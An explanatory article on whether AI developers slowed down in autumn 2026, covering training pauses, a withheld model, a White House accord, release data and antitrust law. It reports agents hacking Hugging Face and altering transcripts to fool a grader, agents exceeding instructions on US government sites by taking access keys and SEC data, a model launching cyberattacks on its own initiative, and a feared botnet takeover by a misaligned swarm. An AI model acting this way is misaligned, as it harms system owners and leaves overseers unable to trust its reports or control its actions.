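In September 2026 the heads of the leading US developers publicly agreed that AI was advancing too fast, and that autumn two of the companies held back at some loss to themselves. This was a rough test of whether developers slow down when their rivals give warnings and hold back. There was no control group, so nobody can say how fast the developers would have moved without the warnings.

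### From a joint pause to "pacing"

Anthropic had raised the idea of a joint pause in June. Jack Clark, one of its founders, and Marina Favaro, the head of its research institute, wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. According to the Associated Press, they wanted developers to be able to check that rivals had slowed down, because otherwise the least cautious could catch up. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, calls this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, since at least one rival would always refuse.

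In July OpenAI tested how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* describes how the agents contacted one another through a shared software repository and hacked Hugging Face, where they expected to find some of the answers. They then altered transcripts of their work to fool the automated grader.

OpenAI paused some of its training in response. The Associated Press dates this first pause to July, while Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* dates it to August. OpenAI said the pause lasted two weeks, according to UNIAN's *OpenAI призупинила навчання новітніх ШІ-моделей через втрату контролю над ними*. The Los Angeles Times reported on 14 September that training had resumed.

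OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly agreed with him and gave his figure of more than 10 percent. The same day, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

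In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The second was that a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) points out that he did not explain how he arrived at this forecast. Rivals who learned of his worry therefore could not check whether he was right.

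Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
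3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* lists four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis thought the details needed work but called the direction correct, according to *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026). None of them promised a particular speed. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (*Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down,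 Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Outlook India).

Altman also told Fortune that it was an "ill-advised moment" for a share listing and that OpenAI would not list in 2026. AI shares fell the next Monday and recovered within about two weeks.

Neither government that could have enforced a slowdown wanted one. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later in September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers, but Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

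### A second pause, a cancelled release and an accord

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, AsiaOne, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced its second pause on Friday 25 September. Hours earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one incident, agents found keys that gave developers access to Department of Education data, and in another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI developed (Condon, 2026).

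It is unclear when the second pause ended. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which suggests that the pause was short, although the company may have done most of the model's training before the pause.

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain, its head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and making it persist when a task gets difficult. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models but not good enough at staying within its authority. AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) treats the decision as final, while Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) calls it a delay. In effect, OpenAI skipped one version and released the next.

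AFP also reports that the UK AI Security Institute published its results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra on the same day. In simulations, that model carried out cyberattacks on its own initiative far more often than two of its predecessors. Rivals could read those results, but OpenAI based its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra on internal tests.

The next day Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control for each company that trains frontier models:

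- internal controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Trump called it "morally binding". AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that every signatory already had all four layers and had publicly called for more. None of the layers limits a company's speed, so Gan expects the accord to have no effect on the race.

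### Did the race slow down?

Developers went on releasing models at a rapid rate.

| Release | Date in 2026 | Days after Amodei's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 10 |
| Four Gemini 4 models from Google | Mid-October to 18 November | About 33 to 67 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer | 4 November | 53 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 58 |
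| GPT-6.2 Astra | By 17 November | 66 at most |

The release dates come from Tech Trenches for Claude, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) for Gemini, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) for Kimi, and the research group Epoch AI for GPT-6.2 Astra.

These models were also better than the ones before. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. GPT-6 Astra, released nine days before the essay, held the record with a score of 169. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in its newsletter of 11 November, and later found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, which would be 2.6 points in the 67 days between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, but it rose by 5. One new model can easily put the index above its trend for a while, but these figures show no sign of a slowdown.

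However, release dates are a poor measure of how developers responded to the warnings. Anthropic must have finished most of its work on Opus 5.5 before Amodei published his essay. If developers cut back on training in the autumn, releases might not slow until well into 2027. Evidence from inside the companies is more useful, and METR's study of Anthropic, which ran until late October, found rapid acceleration.

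Developers also kept preparing for growth. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. The list includes $500 billion of deals for computing power and an in-house chip design team. Amodei replied with a list of decisions in which Anthropic had given something up, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

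The clearest evidence of slowing came from Anthropic on 30 November, when Amodei published the second part of his essay. The company had delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, until January. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it had also reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was reassigning more than 100 others. It would delay pretraining again if its safeguards were not good enough by January.

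Anthropic also began testing a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that period, it will not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable, but safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he presented Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

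Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports. For a company with a three-month lead, six weeks is almost half of it. But the delay may do little to postpone the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model:

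| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept throughout the takeoff | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait, for every improvement to a model | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges. By the same model, the six-week pretraining delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. A developer that delays pretraining can therefore fall behind its rivals without delaying dangerous capabilities by much.

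### Who matched whom

Most of what happened in September was talk, but there were also several acts of restraint. The table shows the likely losses from each act and whether a rival did the same.

| Act | Likely cost | Stated reason | Did a rival match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first training pause | Two weeks of some training | The Hugging Face hack and signs of dangerous hacking ability | No sign of it |
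| Anthropic admits evaluators | Staff time and some risk to secrets | To let others verify its safety practices | Yes, OpenAI promised the same at once |
| OpenAI rules out a 2026 listing | Later access to public investors' money | An "ill-advised moment" | No, Anthropic listed in November |
| OpenAI's second training pause | A "real competitive cost", according to OpenAI | Safety and security work after agents exceeded their instructions | Possibly, by Anthropic's delay |
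| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost sales from a finished model | Poor results in internal tests | Only partly, since Anthropic later held back some releases for another reason |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment | No sign of it by early December |

Rivals were quickest to copy the easiest step. That fits Amodei's account of how good practices spread. In the second part of the essay, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He finds that once a few have done so, other companies become much more interested in those practices. Competition for recruits gives companies a reason to admit evaluators even if they have no view about the level of risk, but less reason to slow down, because a developer that falls behind may find it harder to recruit.

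Even the evaluators may not have been fully comparable to bank supervisors, given the limits on their access that thezvi reported. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that supervision works in banking because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at an AI company is either paid about as well as its staff, with money from the industry's backers, or likely to apply for a better-paid job there.

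The pauses came closer to coordinated de-escalation. OpenAI stopped training on 25 September, and by 26 October Anthropic had reported in its prospectus a delay of its own. But neither company cited the other's restraint as its reason, and each had security problems to fix. On 30 November OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) adds that OpenAI cited the cost of its September pause as a reason for common standards. OpenAI apparently did not see Anthropic's delay as a response to its own pause.

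None of these acts followed a published probability of catastrophe. OpenAI's first pause came closest, because it followed evidence that Astra was nearing the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Anthropic's August risk report graded the risk from misaligned models as "low", but that grade covered the models Anthropic had in July. Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slowdown weeks later because he was worried about the following year's models. The published grade was therefore of little use to a rival trying to predict what Anthropic would do.

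OpenAI has promised to publish a different figure, its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that a model gave to the *n* words that actually came next, its perplexity is

(1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. OpenAI wants developers to use perplexity and other tests to agree on capability thresholds, which a developer could cross only by showing that it had adequate safeguards.

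Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure. But according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates it on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check the result. Perplexity measures capability rather than risk, so publishing it could help developers verify one another's pace but would also show them who is ahead.

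### Other explanations for the restraint

Security incidents are the simplest explanation for OpenAI's pauses. Both came soon after the company disclosed that its agents had done things nobody had authorized, and a company might stop training to fix that even if it had no rivals. Bad publicity and the threat of regulation could have had the same effect. On 30 September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, disclosed a weeks-old investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, according to AI Central. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

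Some critics suspect that Anthropic just missed its schedule. Hot Air, a partisan blog, quotes a social media post accusing the company of presenting a late start as moral restraint. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see pretraining begin. Its author still believes there was a real delay, because Anthropic's October prospectus mentioned one of more than a month, and the company risked legal claims if it misled investors. But that does not show how much Anthropic gave up, or whether it was ready to start in November.

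OpenAI postponed its share listing, while Anthropic went ahead with its own. OpenAI's delay looks like restraint but could equally have been a judgement about the market. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but concludes that it comes second to his commercial ambitions because he was "not worried enough to delay going public". In Amodei's defence, he believes that Anthropic can influence the industry more as a leading developer, which requires money, though the same belief would also justify racing.

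A more serious charge is that the leading companies want rules that would hurt their competitors more than themselves, which economists call raising rivals' costs. A safety audit that cost $50 million a year would equal 0.1 percent of annual sales for a developer that sells $50 billion, but 10 percent for one that sells $500 million. Il Foglio applies this argument to the evaluators, whom Anthropic admitted voluntarily and then asked governments to require elsewhere. The analyst Gil Luria told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI had grown large enough to shape regulation and prevent competition. According to AI Central, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has also described their safety campaign as an attempt to lock out competitors.

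This charge fits the companies' support for audits better than it fits their pauses. A developer that wanted only to burden its rivals would not stop its own training before any law applied to them. Anthropic also held back Mythos from February to June, and Amodei says it probably gave up much of a several-month lead by doing so. The rules he proposes would apply to frontier companies and not to small ones, but Hot Air quotes a claim that draft legislation circulated by Anthropic set the threshold at about 1 percent of the computing power used for today's frontier models. If that is accurate, the rules would reach well beyond frontier companies.

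Self-interest doesn't make the warnings false, though it does make them weaker evidence of danger.

### What competition law allows

Developers who wanted to slow down together also faced a legal problem. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Act allows a company to slow down by itself, even if it does so because it expects its rivals to follow. Lawyers use the term "parallel conduct" for companies acting alike without an agreement.

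The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Telephone and internet subscribers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Court dismissed the case because each company could have had its own reasons to stay out, and the subscribers had offered no facts that suggested an agreement. By this standard, if developer A publishes a risk estimate and pauses, and developer B reads it and decides to pause too, they have probably not broken the law, but they may well have if they promised each other to pause.

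Courts can also infer an agreement that nobody wrote down. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, demanding that they impose minimum ticket prices on its competitors. Each letter named all eight recipients, so every distributor knew that the others had received it. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court held that they had conspired. The letters created something close to common knowledge, and a public risk estimate helps developers coordinate in the same way. The more clearly developers show that each is relying on the others, the more their conduct looks like an agreement.

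Public statements can count as evidence too. In 2016 a federal judge allowed passengers to proceed with a case against the four largest US airlines, partly because executives had publicly praised "capacity discipline", or limiting the number of seats. The FTC can also act against an invitation to collude that nobody accepts. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper inserts, whose chief executive had told investors that Valassis would stop competing for its only rival's customers if the rival left Valassis's customers alone. A developer that announces "we will pause if our competitors do" is making a similar offer, although a court might view its purpose differently.

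On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. They allege that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The speed of the endorsements may help the subscribers' case. But the leaders had their own reasons to worry, and all of the companies kept releasing better models. The evidence that rivals hardly slowed is discouraging for safety, but it helps the companies' defence.

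Even a weak case can make developers cautious. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, and each defendant can be liable for the full amount. If an illegal agreement cost 50 million subscribers $20 each, the loss would be $1 billion and the award $3 billion.

A safety motive is not a reliable defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. A 1969 case shows why enforcers distrust agreements about the pace of technology. The US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to delay equipment that would reduce pollution, and the companies settled without a trial. An agreement to slow AI would be meant to improve safety, but companies could also use talks about the pace of development to protect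 their profits.

Developers have much more freedom to lobby together for a legal limit on the pace of AI development than to agree on one themselves. Since a 1961 case about railroads that campaigned against truckers, the Supreme Court has generally protected joint lobbying from competition law, even when it aims to harm competitors.

Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let developers discuss joint limits on pace, according to Miller. Some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies objected that it could strengthen the largest developers, as PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead. Altman said that safety work doesn't need to wait for a waiver. For its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the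 US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The government can issue guidance explaining which kinds of cooperation it does not intend to challenge. The Justice Department already does this for individual plans in business review letters. A letter could, for example, cover an exchange of safety test results but exclude talks about prices or release dates. But a letter would not stop subscribers from suing, so developers might still avoid agreeing on a common speed. The law that Amodei proposed in November would avoid this problem, because a public agency would set the limits and each developer would only have to obey them.
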